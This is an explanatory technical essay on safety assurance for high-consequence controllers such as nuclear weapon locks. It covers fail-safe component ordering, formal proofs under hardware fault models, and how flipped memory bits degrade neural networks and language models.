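Spray and Cooper also argue that the equipment that carries the signal to the lock needs no accident analysis, provided it never stores the sequence. Such equipment receives one pulse and passes it on, and it holds no information about the next. However a fire damaged the equipment, it would still have to produce the whole sequence pulse by pulse to open the lock.

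If a controller keeps the sequence in memory, however, one wrong jump in its program could start the routine that sends all 20 pulses in the right order. The chance of a false signal would then be roughly the chance of that one wrong jump, and safety would again depend on the logic of a damaged chip. Cooper's *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* discusses systems that hold the signal in an intermediate memory, and warns that misusing such signals can create a false sense of complacency.

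This division of labor greatly reduces what engineers must prove about the electronics. They don't need to model how a controller behaves in a fire if it holds nothing dangerous and the barrier works. They must still show that no copy of the sequence remains in a buffer or an old test routine, a requirement that a functional specification can easily omit. They also need the signal source and the lock to behave predictably in an accident.

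Formal proof can help with one part of the lock's job, accepting the right sequence and no other. Ruthruff and colleagues tried this on abstract circuits that recognize strings of bits. A program generated more than 7,000 circuits, some correct and some with rare errors, and the model checker NuSMV classified every one correctly. Running 1,000 random tests on each faulty 32-bit circuit revealed none of the errors. These results concern only the logic of recognition, and a real lock with perfect logic could still open because heat has bent it.

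The controller's ordinary behavior also matters, because Donnell's wording of the accident limit covers only the time before the weapon receives its enabling signals. If a specification error makes a working controller send those signals without authorization, the lock opens as designed, and the barrier will already be open in any accident that follows.

### Which part fails first in a fire

No barrier survives every fire. Inoperability, the third principle, therefore requires that some part essential to a detonation fail permanently before the barrier does. For every credible accident, the designers want

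time when the weapon becomes inoperable < time when isolation fails

This is an environment assumption, as in the zoo turnstile example, but about materials rather than memory cells. If one part melts at a much lower temperature than another, engineers have good reason to expect it to fail first.

The difference in melting points is not enough, though. In an invented example, the essential part fails at 200°C and the barrier at 600°C, and both start at 20°C. If both warm by 10 degrees a minute, the essential part fails after 18 minutes and the barrier after 58. But if the flames are next to the barrier and heat it by 60 degrees a minute, it fails in less than 10 minutes, while the essential part still works. The two parts should therefore sit close together, so that they are exposed to the same heat. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the parts were not always close together in the first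 generation of these devices, and that a local hot spot could make the barrier fail before the essential part.

According to a slide from Sandia National Laboratories, a very severe environment "is not necessarily the most hazardous". One possible reason is that a fierce fire engulfing the whole weapon may quickly make it inoperable, whereas a smaller fire in the wrong place may reverse the order in which components fail. Engineers who test only the most intense fire could miss this reversal.

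A part that reliably fails in a fire may still survive crushing or an electrical surge, so designers need a separate argument for each kind of accident and for combinations of them. The "always" requirement limits designers further, because a part that fails at too low a temperature might not survive the heat of normal service.

### Independent layers

*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) explains how Sandia divides the numerical goals among three safety layers, each with a failure probability below one in a thousand. Two of the layers are for accidents, and the product of their limits is one in a million. Including the third layer, which is for normal conditions, makes the product one in a billion.

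As with the three voting channels, the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one kind of accident, making up a thousandth of the total, always defeated both accident layers, they would fail together a thousand times as often as the limit allows. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this.

Designers therefore try to give the layers different causes of failure, for example by using different materials, different kinds of energy or separate design teams. They also need to keep each layer's barrier close to the part that should fail first, so that both are exposed to the same heat, and to space the layers far enough apart that one hot spot does not reach both. Plummer and Greenwood report that weapons have not always had a fully separate set of parts for each lock, partly because space is limited. Brewer cautions that it is tempting to rely on independence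 without a sufficient technical basis.

### How engineers test the physical assumptions

Testing cannot confirm these probabilities directly. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one layer meets its one-in-a-thousand goal, and only for one set of conditions. Many such tests destroy the hardware. Donnell adds that suitable facilities are lacking and that no number of tests could cover all possible accidents. Brewer describes the safety requirements as "asserted" on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

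These numbers understate the case for the assertion, because tests of materials, unlike tests of logic, support conclusions about conditions between those tested. If samples of one part consistently melt near 200°C and samples of another survive past 600°C, engineers don't need to test thousands of fires to be confident that the first part will fail before the second under even heating. They have more reason to doubt that a real fire would heat the parts evenly, and that the parts in the weapon match the samples. To address the second doubt, Donnell describes special controls on the design and manufacture of safety-critical parts, and destructive tests of some parts during the weapons' service life.

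The first problem depends more on judgment, so it matters who reviews it. After bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, Sandia set up a safety assessment group, separate from the designers, with its own budget and managers. Plummer and Greenwood write that such assessors list where a weapon departs from the principles rather than rating it as acceptable. The departures were large in the oldest weapons in the 1998 stockpile, which had no locks of this kind and, in some cases, no room for them. Donnell concedes that even in newer designs, some aspects never reach the perfection that the term "assured safety" implies.

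## Proofs that include the hardware fault

A barrier can protect a weapon from a controller that no longer behaves as a logic circuit. Many faults are milder, such as a flipped bit or a broken sensor in a circuit that otherwise works. Engineers can add these faults to the model and try to prove that the most important properties still hold. This requires a fault model, which lists the hardware faults that the analysis allows for, how many can occur, and when.

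### A faulty device as an abstraction

A sound logic gate gives one output for each combination of inputs, while an unreliable gate may give either 0 or 1. A model of a device that may be faulty therefore allows everything the sound device does, and more, so it is an abstraction of the sound design. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015) build a method on this fact in *Leveraging Abstraction to Establish Out-of-Nominal Safety Properties*. "Out-of-nominal" is Sandia's term for what a digital system does when its hardware no longer behaves as designed. If engineers prove that something never happens in the looser model, the same proof covers the sound device and every faulty device whose behavior the model allows.

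The model describes a gate that may or may not be dead, so it includes everything a working gate does as well as what a dead one does.

The researchers say the method may need little additional work, because engineers already use abstractions to make proofs manageable. Johnson-Freyd, Hulette and Ariola report in *Verification by way of refinement* that Sandia engineers build and refine abstract models early in the design of safety-critical systems. Some tools also find abstractions automatically. They start with a very coarse model and add detail only when the checker reports a violation that the real design could not produce. When the proof succeeds, the model may still omit much of the design, and faults confined to the omitted parts cannot break the property. Mayo says this information about robustness comes "for free".

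For example, an analyst might let a sensor send arbitrary signals just to save computing time. If the proof succeeds, it also shows that the property holds when the sensor is broken.

### The turnstile under faults

The example in the 2015 paper is a simplified version of Jackson and Zave's turnstile. It has three variables, each true or false: L (the barrier is locked), C (a coin has arrived) and P (someone has pushed through). Coins and pushes may come at any step, because visitors control them. The controller sets the lock. A simple rule for a sound controller is

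L′ = (¬C ∧ L) ∨ (¬C ∧ P)

where L′ is the value of L at the next step. The first term keeps a locked barrier locked if nobody has paid, and the second locks it again after a visitor has gone through. Mayo and colleagues identify ¬C ∧ L as the safety-critical term. Engineers who want to protect only this term would require of a faulty controller that

(¬C ∧ L) → L′

and let it do anything in all other situations.

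| Situation | Sound controller | Controller with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, no coin | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Locked, coin arrives | Unlocks | Either |
| Unlocked, no coin, someone pushes | Locks | Either |
| Unlocked, no coin, nobody pushes | Stays unlocked | Either |
| Unlocked, coin arrives | Stays unlocked | Either |

In every row, the faulty controller may do whatever the sound one does, so the sound controller is a refinement of the faulty one. The researchers used the TLC model checker to confirm this relationship for their own pair of models. They also checked that each model satisfies whichever of four safety properties apply to it.

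The faulty turnstile may refuse a visitor who has paid, so the "always" requirement can no longer be guaranteed. Neither can the part of the "never" requirement that says entries must never outnumber coins, because the barrier may stay unlocked after one coin and let in a crowd. The only remaining guarantee is that a locked barrier stays locked until a coin arrives. For a weapon controller, the equivalent might be that no output comes before the first authorization, with no guarantee about what happens afterwards. Someone has to decide whether that is enough, and the method does not help them do so.

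The table also excludes some faults. If a particle flips L while the barrier is locked, the barrier unlocks without a coin, which the first row forbids. The proof therefore covers any fault in the logic that relocks the barrier, but none in the memory of L or in the circuit that computes ¬C ∧ L. Engineers thus learn which parts they have to protect in some other way.

### Two routes from the design to the fail-safe requirements

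Sandia's engineers summarize the method in a square diagram, which Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017), in *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, reproduce. The sound design and its ordinary requirements are on one side of the square, and the failure modes and the fail-safe requirements on the other. Each arrow points to something more abstract:

sound design → nominal requirements → fail-safe requirements

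sound design → failure modes → fail-safe requirements

Both routes show that the sound design meets the fail-safe requirements. Only the route through the failure modes covers broken hardware, because the other route does not include faults in the proof.

The square works only if the fail-safe requirements are weaker than the ordinary ones. Mayo states this assumption and sets aside requirements that apply only after a fault. Real systems have such requirements. For example, the altitude switch must turn on a warning light when all three altimeters fail, and a controller may have to shut down when it finds a memory error it cannot repair. Engineers would have to prove these properties separately.

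### Stable and chaotic logic

The circuit that computes the critical term is itself exposed to particles, so the Sandia researchers asked whether some circuit designs resist flips better than others. They used Boolean networks, a model from biology in which each node is 0 or 1 and calculates its next value from the values of a few other nodes.

The average number of inputs per node, k, largely determines how errors spread. If each node follows a random rule, changing one input changes its output about half the time. Each node feeds k others on average, so one wrong bit produces about k/2 wrong bits at the next step. For k = 1.5, the average number of wrong bits shrinks by a quarter each step and is about 0.01 after 15 steps. For k = 2.5, the number grows by a quarter each step until errors fill much of the network.

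Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015), in *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints*, generated random networks of 20 nodes and kept those that worked as half-adders, circuits that add two one-bit numbers. They then introduced errors in 1% of the bits. The stable network in the 2017 slides, with k = 1.5, had an average of 0.10 wrong output bits, and the chaotic one, with k = 2.5, had 0.73. Choosing each of the two output bits by coin toss would give an average of 1 wrong bit.

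The researchers also used NuSMV to check every possible single flip. The stable half-adder could give a wrong answer only if the flip came in the last 5 of 20 time steps, because it corrected earlier errors. A flip at any step could corrupt the chaotic half-adder's answer. For the turnstile, they laid out the steps as 20 tiers of gates that compute ¬C ∧ L. The stable version withstood any single flip in the first 15 tiers, while the chaotic version could fail even when NuSMV allowed flips only in the first tier.

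The half-adder and turnstile results are probably one result, since the turnstile test seems to have used the same pair of networks under another name. The half-adder property concerns the carry bit, which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and the turnstile's ¬C ∧ L is also an "and" of two inputs. Both checks read the inputs at nodes 0 and 1 and the output at node 18.

The stable network still leaves up to a quarter of its tiers vulnerable. For the unprotected 200-bit controller in the earlier calculation, fewer than one upset in 7,000 could be allowed to lead to a detonation. Williams (2026), in *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software*, points out that if a particle hits the final gate in a chain, nothing earlier in the chain can prevent the wrong output.

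An engineer who needed only this function would use a single gate, which gives particles one target instead of 400. The researchers reasonably chose oversized circuits to represent more complicated logic, but two networks are a small sample of such logic.

### Do provable designs also resist unforeseen faults?

The network experiments relate to a broader hypothesis from Mayo and colleagues, who suggest that designs simple and constrained enough for formal proof also resist failures nobody foresaw, much as living things resist damage because evolution has favored stable ones. If they are right, formal methods would protect a controller against some failures that the engineers' proofs don't cover.

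Their evidence comes from software. Experts attacked a drone whose control program was written in Ivory, a restricted programming language, and afterwards people called it "unhackable". Random tests found no errors in the core of the CompCert compiler. The researchers cite Woodcock and colleagues (2009), who observed that programs have fewer faults when developers begin with a formal model, even if they prove nothing later. LLVM, another compiler, received some formal analysis after it was designed, and random tests suggest it is no more robust than its competitors.

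This is weak evidence for a claim about hardware faults, since none of the examples involves a flipped bit. CompCert's core is also the part its developers had proved correct, so finding no errors there is roughly what we should expect. The drone's language prevents a class of memory errors that attackers commonly exploit, which is a valuable but predictable benefit. Teams that begin with a formal model may also be more careful or better funded.

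However, deleting two of three copies of a variable, as in the earlier example, makes a program easier to prove correct but also easier for a hardware fault to corrupt.

Mayo and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that they were waiting for more data from real projects. When Armstrong and colleagues presented the hypothesis again in 2019, they gave the same examples. Simple designs may well have fewer places where a fault can do harm, but nobody could responsibly use the hypothesis to lower an estimate of residual risk.

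### Comparing a circuit with a faulty copy of itself

Engineers can also check every part of a circuit without first deciding which properties are critical. Fey, Sülflow and Drechsler (2009), in *Computing Bounds for Fault Tolerance using Formal Techniques*, compare the circuit with a copy in which each component g has an imaginary switch p:

¬p → (g′ = g)

The component's output g′ is the normal value g if the switch is off, and can be anything if the switch is on. Both circuits start in the same state and receive the same inputs, and exactly one switch may be on, for one step. A program called a SAT solver then searches for a starting state, a sequence of inputs and a choice of switch that make the circuits' outputs differ within a fixed number of steps.

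A component is robust if its faults always disappear or trigger an alarm in time. It is not robust if the solver finds a difference in the outputs before any alarm is triggered. If the outputs agree but the internal states still differ when the time runs out, the component stays unclassified. The share of robust components is a lower bound on the circuit's robustness, and adding the share of unclassified components gives an upper bound.

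For a small circuit that sends data with an error-correcting code, the bounds began at about 2% and 99%. After six steps, when the data had passed through the circuit, both bounds were 70%.

For one small test circuit with three-way voting, the bounds stayed at 34% and 98%. The voter hid a flip in one channel but did not remove it. When the researchers added an alarm that sounds whenever the channels disagree, both bounds became 98%.

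That figure counts a component as robust if the alarm sounds no later than the wrong output appears. In a weapon, an alarm that sounds at the same moment as an irreversible action is useless unless something can still block the action. The figure is also a percentage of components, not a probability of harm. *RobuCheck*, by Frehse, Fey and colleagues, examined a similar circuit and traced the remaining 2% to the inputs and the logic that drives the final output. A wrong final output is the failure that designers of a weapon controller are trying to prevent.

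Frehse and colleagues also compared proof with simulation on that circuit. Two formal methods took 12 and 19 seconds to classify every component. A simulator ran more than two million random trials in 50 seconds and reached the same classification, but it could not rule out other weak components.

The method becomes harder to apply as circuits grow. The largest circuits in the 2009 experiments had about 4,000 components, and for many of the larger ones the researchers could not compute the exact set of reachable states within five hours. They had to use approximations, which widened the gap between the bounds. A controller as simple as Sandia's may well be small enough for the method to handle.

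The method uses the sound circuit as the specification, so nobody has to write properties and none can be forgotten. For the same reason, it cannot find design mistakes. If the sound controller wrongly accepts Monday's code on Friday, a faulty copy that also accepts it will pass the comparison. The comparison is also stricter than the Sandia abstraction, because it fails a circuit even if a bit flip changes only a display.

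### The smallest sets of faults that cause harm

Deductive cause-consequence analysis starts with a known hazard and uses a model checker to find every minimal critical fault set for it. Such a set is a combination of faults that can cause the hazard, but no longer can if any one fault is removed.

*Fault-Aware Modeling and Specification for Efficient Formal Safety Analysis* (Habermaier, Knapp and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a pump that fills a pressure tank. A sensor reports when the tank is full, and the controller stops the pump. If the sensor fails to report, a timer stops the pump after 60 seconds. The model includes four possible faults: the sensor misses a full tank, the sensor misses an empty one, the timer fails, or the pump fails. The hazard is that the tank bursts.

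The analyst can check the design with no faults, then with each fault alone, then with each pair. Only one pair, the failure to detect a full tank and the failed timer, bursts the tank. Larger sets that contain this pair need no check, since they are certainly dangerous but not minimal. Only two sets of three faults remain to be checked, and both are harmless, so 13 checks cover all 16 combinations.

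In the toy controller, suppose the device is in storage and nobody has entered a code. If the fault model contains a flip of the code bit, a false flight reading, and a short circuit on the output wire, the two minimal sets of faults are the short circuit alone and the flip combined with the false reading. Engineers would deal with the short circuit first. They would also ask whether one event, such as a hard knock, could cause both faults in the pair.

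The search takes more computation as the fault list grows. Habermaier and colleagues note that n faults that can come and go at any time may multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. To speed up the search, they let a fault occur in the model only when it would make a difference. For example, a timer failure has no effect while the tank is half full, so the checker need not consider it then. This made some analyses up to a thousand times faster.

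### Checking redundancy in the program itself

A type system can enforce software protection against hardware faults. Ordinary types stop a program from adding a number to a name. In a fault-tolerant type system, each value also belongs to one of two copies of the calculation, and the type checker rejects any program that mixes them. The two copies must agree before a result leaves the processor. If a single fault corrupts one copy, the two disagree and the program stops before it produces a wrong output.

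Researchers at Princeton University designed a system of this kind for assembly language in 2007. Working at that level helps because a compiler may delete the second copy as redundant, and a type checker run on the compiled code will detect that it is missing.

The guarantee typically covers only one fault per run and relies on trustworthy hardware to make the comparison. Stopping the program helps only with the "never" requirement.

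### How quickly the combinations grow

Most of these proofs allow only one fault at a time, largely because of the arithmetic. If a controller has 200 bits and runs for 1,000 steps, one flip can happen in 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 ways. The number of ways to have two flips is

200,000 × 199,999 / 2 ≈ 20 billion

and for three it is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. A program that simulated a million cases per second would finish the single flips in a fifth of a second and the pairs in under six hours. The triples would take about 42 years, and all this would cover only one sequence of inputs.

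A model checker does better because it combines all the runs that reach the same state. The analyst can give the model a counter of remaining flips and let any bit change while the counter is above zero. But each flip can lead to states that the fault-free design never reaches, so the search may still grow sharply.

Abstraction can avoid the need to check many of the fault patterns one by one. Suppose the critical property depends on only 10 of the 200 bits. The analyst can let the other 190 take any value at every step, which covers all 2^190,000 patterns of flips in them at once. The 10 critical bits still have 10,000 possible single flips and about 50 million pairs, which are few enough to check. This works only if the property doesn't depend on the other bits, so a design that keeps its critical logic small and separate is much easier to prove safe under faults.

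Fey and colleagues justify the limit of one fault by assuming that a second is very unlikely to occur before the first is detected. This assumption is good for background neutrons but not for a nuclear burst.

### A design argument for two faults

If a particle corrupts an address in a processor, the program may jump to code that it doesn't yet have permission to run. What happens next depends on the contents of the processor's registers, and Williams, an engineer at Sandia, argues that modeling all the possibilities is impractical.

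He proposes instead to design for the worst case in any irreversible operation that must happen at most once and only with authorization, such as opening the outer door of a spacecraft's airlock. The designer assumes that the program will jump straight to the dangerous code and that the registers will happen to hold values that let it run. To make this harmless, the hardware starts out unable to perform the operation. It can do so only after several steps in the right order, using outside information that the device never stores. The unique signals described earlier use the same principle.

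Although Williams presents this as an alternative to modeling failures, his argument has much in common with the Sandia abstraction. Both assume that the untrusted part can do almost anything, then show that the critical property does not depend on what it does.

Williams concludes that two independent faults cannot trigger the operation, and he leaves three or more out of scope. He supports this with two tables that cover each state of the hardware and software. He does not report running a model checker or testing a device built this way. In several entries, he calls a transition impossible because no fault could produce the necessary information, so his conclusion depends on that assumption.

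Part of Williams's analysis also treats flips in two similar bits on one chip as independent. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, and a false signal can arise in two places, the chance of a false signal through an input that should be disabled is 2 × (10⁻⁶)², or two in a trillion. If one event could flip both bits, this estimate would be far too low. Williams recommends the technique for conditions where faults are common, but a third fault is also more likely in those conditions.

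His July 2026 paper is Sandia's most recent public work on this problem and is mainly about design. The laboratory's recent formal research also covers other subjects. Its *Improving assurance of high-consequence systems using formal methods and automated reasoning* (2025) describes ways to calculate the worst rounding error in a program. Rounding errors can occur even on hardware that has no faults.

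### When the fault model is wrong

A fault model is a specification, so it can be wrong in the same ways. An analyst may overlook a fault, or assume that a particle flips only one bit when it sometimes flips two. The proof will still succeed, and it may be more misleading than an ordinary proof, because readers see that it covers hardware faults and may not ask which ones.

The fault models in this section leave out some faults. In the method of Fey and colleagues, a faulty component can send out any value, but every gate that reads it receives the same one. This excludes an intermediate voltage that one gate reads as 0 and another as 1. An analyst who thought of this fault could include it by giving each of those gates its own arbitrary value.

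Engineers can compare a fault model with experiments because it describes physical events, whereas no experiment shows whether people have chosen the right requirement. Mayo writes that engineers must model the physical processes behind a failure to confirm that those processes match the abstract failure modes. The analog simulation of a struck circuit, described earlier, is one way to do this.

Simulation can correct an assumption about which bits flip together, for example. But the engineers still choose where the particle strikes, how much charge it leaves and which part of the circuit to simulate in detail. If they overlook a connection between two parts, the simulation will probably omit it too.

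Beam tests don't depend on that choice, because the neutrons hit every part of the real chip, so they can reveal faults that the analyst never considered. Williams cites a paper by Barker, Ryden and Hands on neutron tests of commercial memory chips. Its title mentions "micro-latch" effects as well as upsets. If these are small, local versions of latch-up, a model that contains only momentary flips would leave them out.

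The numerical goals for weapons are harder to meet. The neutron experiment described earlier produced no double flips within a word, but for the 200-bit controller with error correction, that result is still consistent with a risk of up to 1.6 in a billion over 30 years. To lower that bound to one in a hundred billion, which is 1% of the limit for premature detonation, engineers would need to observe about three million upsets without a double flip. At that experiment's rate, this would take about 260 days of beam time. A chip with ten times as much memory would cut it to 26 days, so the test is feasible, but it would cover only one type of memory cell and one kind of radiation.

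Engineers can also make the fault model less likely to be wrong by assuming less, which is probably the best argument for the Sandia method. If the model lets a part of the circuit do anything, no unexpected fault confined to that part can invalidate the proof. The proof then depends on assumptions about the few parts that remain trusted, and engineers can concentrate their simulations and beam tests on those.

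However, some part has to remain trusted. If a fire can affect every part of the chip, an accurate model must allow the controller's output to take any value, and no proof about the controller can then show that the output stays off.

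## What flipped bits do to a neural network

Engineers can prove a small controller safe under faults when its critical property depends on a few bits that they can identify and protect. A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on its weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A modest language model has 8 billion weights, and because nobody chose their values individually, nobody can say in advance which ones matter for safety. The weights are stored in ordinary memory, where particles, defective chips and attackers can change them.

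### Why the position of the flipped bit matters

Most networks store their weights as floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. In the 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (a power of two) and 23 give the fraction, which holds the digits. A weight of 0.5 is stored as 1.0 × 2⁻¹. Flipping its top exponent bit raises the exponent by 128, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit instead changes the original weight to 0.50000006.

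Some networks store weights in shorter formats to save memory. One such format, bfloat16, keeps all eight exponent bits but drops most of the fraction bits. Another stores each weight as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a step size shared across the layer. The top bit counts for −128 steps, so a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps. The table shows how bit flips change a weight of 0.5. For the integer format, it assumes that the largest weight in the layer is 1, so one step is 1/127 and the closest available value to 0.5 is 0.504.

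| Format | Exponent bits | After the most damaging flip | After a flip of the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.50000006 |
| 16-bit floating point | 5 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.504 |
| 8-bit integer | none | −0.504 | 0.512 |

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, in eight small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They tested 11 larger image classifiers more selectively. They call a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduces the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In most of the networks, 40% to 50% of the weights were vulnerable, mainly because of the top exponent bit. Nearly all the weights are between −2 and 2, where that bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes the weight enormously larger. The next few exponent bits are usually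 1 already, and flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight. In the five networks for which they report the direction of the flips, no flip from 1 to 0 did serious damage.

Every floating-point weight has one top exponent bit. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 therefore halves the memory that particles can hit but leaves the number of these dangerous bits the same.

### How an error fades or spreads

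A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with 0. Suppose a neuron has inputs 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, all in 16-bit floating point. The correct sum is 0.6. If the last bit of the first weight flips, the sum becomes 0.6005. If its top exponent bit flips, the sum becomes about 32,768, and the next layer receives a number far larger than its other inputs. But if the top exponent bit of the third weight flips, the sum falls to about −20,000, which ReLU replaces with 0, so the neuron's output is wrong by only 0.6.

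Hong and colleagues checked this explanation by training two networks that differed only in their activation function. About 50% of the weights were vulnerable in the network with ReLU, compared with 99% in the network whose activation function lets negative values through.

A language model passes a list of numbers through a stack of similar blocks, and each block adds its results to the entries. Before using the list, a block normalizes it by dividing every entry by the list's root mean square, a measure of the entries' typical size. If a fault changes the list from 1, −2, 3, 2 to 1, −2, 3, 32,768, the root mean square becomes 16,384. After division, the damaged entry is 2 and the others are nearly 0. Every value is now in the normal range, but the information in the three correct entries is nearly lost.

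Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits at chosen places in three language models with 28 to 32 blocks each. Without faults, Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, answered 85.2% of a set of science questions correctly. An error in any of its first 29 blocks lowered its accuracy to between 81% and 82%, and an error in one of the last three lowered it to just over 80%. They attribute the difference to "self-correction" by the later blocks. The effect is modest, since even an early error lowered accuracy by three to four points.

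Within a block, errors did the least harm in the layer that expands 3,072 numbers into 16,384, and the most in the layer that compresses them again. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion dilutes an error and compression concentrates it. Another possible reason is that the compressing layer's output goes straight into the running list, so nothing weakens a wrong value first.

In an earlier experiment, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found the opposite pattern in VGG16, an image classifier. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, they report that 20 harmful flips chosen in the first layer cut its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. The two results are compatible if later layers amplify small, well-chosen errors, while a single huge error does more harm when few layers remain to reduce it.

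Language models also produce text one piece, or token, at a time, and use each token as input for the next. A brief arithmetic error may therefore change one token and then the rest of the answer. A flipped weight is worse because it affects the calculation of every token until someone reloads the model. Averaged over the three models, success on a set of programming problems fell from 42.4% to 40.2% when the fault hit a calculation during processing of the prompt, and to 38.2% when it hit a weight at that stage.

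### Random flips

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the recent experiments on random faults, described in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. They injected random faults more than 13 million times into language models, most with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. They assumed that error-correcting memory would repair single flips, so each memory fault flipped two bits of one weight. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst combination of model, task and fault.

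Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of single flips. Phi's average score over 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one random flip in a weight, and 61.9% with two flips in the same weight.

These averages hide how unevenly flips do harm. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Phi scored 84.0% without faults. When a flip hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit intermediate result, the score was 62.8%, while flips at the other 15 positions left it above 80%. If flips at those 15 positions had no effect at all, the average over all positions would be

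(62.8 + 15 × 84.0) / 16 ≈ 82.7

which is what Huang and colleagues measured when they chose positions at random. A single bit position thus seems to account for nearly the whole average loss on this task.

Most other flips are harmless. Most of the bits in a 16-bit number belong to its fraction, where a flip changes the value by at most half. A neuron in a language model adds thousands of products, so a modest error in one of them barely changes the sum. The model picks the token with the highest score, and a small change in the scores rarely changes which is highest. Some models also divide their weights among "experts" and use only a few experts for each token, so a flip in an idle expert doesn't affect the output for that token.

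The evidence on experts is mixed. Huang and colleagues found a model with experts more robust to flipped weights than a similar model without them, including on multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues found such a model less robust on multiple-choice questions but more robust when writing text. Both groups note that a fault can make the model use the wrong expert. They tested different models, and neither result establishes a general rule.

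Integer formats prevent the enormous jumps in weight values. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, another image classifier, and its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. For a 32-bit VGG16, Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of reducing accuracy by a tenth, because about 42% of the weights are vulnerable and one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit. The chance that at least one of 100 random flips would do this damage is about 74%. The two networks differ in other ways, but the number format probably explains most of the gap.

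Even storing weights as integers does not rule out a severe failure. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Each trial flipped about three bits in every 10,000. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 it became almost useless at predicting text. When the researchers replayed faults from some of these trials one at a time, they found single flips that caused the collapse on their own. Roughly 85 million weights were exposed, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. If one flip caused each collapse, only about one random flip in four million was this severe.

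A wrong answer caused by a fault may look normal, because a classifier always names one of its categories and a model that answers multiple-choice questions still picks a letter. Average accuracy can also understate how many answers changed, because some faults turn a wrong answer into a right one. On one set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Sun and colleagues saw scores improve under faults in the arithmetic. In other cases, they found that accuracy remained stable but the quality of the text fell significantly. Huang and colleagues report a more visible symptom in DeepSeek's model, which sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

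### 128 billion bits against 200

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights holds 128 billion bits, 640 million times as many as the 200-bit controller. At the upset rate measured in the 28-nanometer chip, the controller would have one upset in about 4 million years at sea level, and the model would have one every 56 hours. At 40,000 feet, the model would have about eight an hour. One flip in 16 would hit the top exponent bit of a weight, or about ten a year at sea level.

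These figures are probably too high for most AI hardware. The measured chip uses static memory, the kind found in processor caches. Most AI calculation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the weights mainly in dynamic memory. Dynamic memory stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and its bits generally flip much less often. If its rate were a hundredth of static memory's, a copy of the model would have an upset about every 230 days. A company running 10,000 copies would still have more than 40 a day.

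Error-correcting memory removes nearly all of these. Suppose the hardware adds seven check bits to every 32 bits of weights, as the 28-nanometer chip does. At the higher, static rate, the model and its check bits would have about 190 upsets a year, and the code would repair every one that affected a single bit. The beam test on that chip implies that at most about one upset in 6,000 flips two bits in the same word, so the model would have at most one such upset in about 31 years. The code would detect it, and software could reload the weights. Two separate particles could also hit the same word, but if the operator reloads the weights daily, the chance of this on a given day is about one in 30 billion.

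Ordinary background radiation is a manageable problem for stored weights if the hardware has error correction and the operator uses it. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that error correction takes up 6.5% of the memory on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU, and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. Systems with such GPUs leave it off by default. Some newer GPUs correct single flips inside the memory chips themselves. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues) points out that small or outdated devices often have no error correction at all, and a device inside a vehicle or a weapon may be both small and old.

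### Wrong arithmetic and damage during training

Error-correcting memory does not protect against wrong results from the processor itself. Engineers call these errors silent data corruption when the hardware raises no error signal. The cause may be a particle strike or a defect in the chip, and a defect can produce wrong results repeatedly.

Such errors often look different from the single bit flips that most studies inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of a production-class GPU's logic gates that took more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned a result into 0, infinity or "not a number" (NaN, the marker for an invalid result). Others flipped bits, but usually more than one at a time, and the errors followed patterns related to the hardware. Experiments that flip one random bit in an intermediate result may therefore misjudge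 how often real arithmetic faults do harm. This is less of a problem for experiments on stored weights, since the 28-nanometer beam test produced only single-bit errors in memory.

Silent corruption during training is harder to undo than corruption during use. When a particle flips a bit in a finished model's weights, the operator can reload the original weights. During training, the program updates the weights at every step, so one wrong calculation changes the starting point for all later steps and may affect the final model.

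*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines training on real machines with known faults. Such machines are rare, and the effect of their faults varied greatly from one to another. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) covers deliberately injected faults. Some produced NaN values or brief spikes in the training loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce), which developers can notice. Others made the weights drift permanently away from those of a fault-free run. Recomputing the latest training step after a suspicious update helped.

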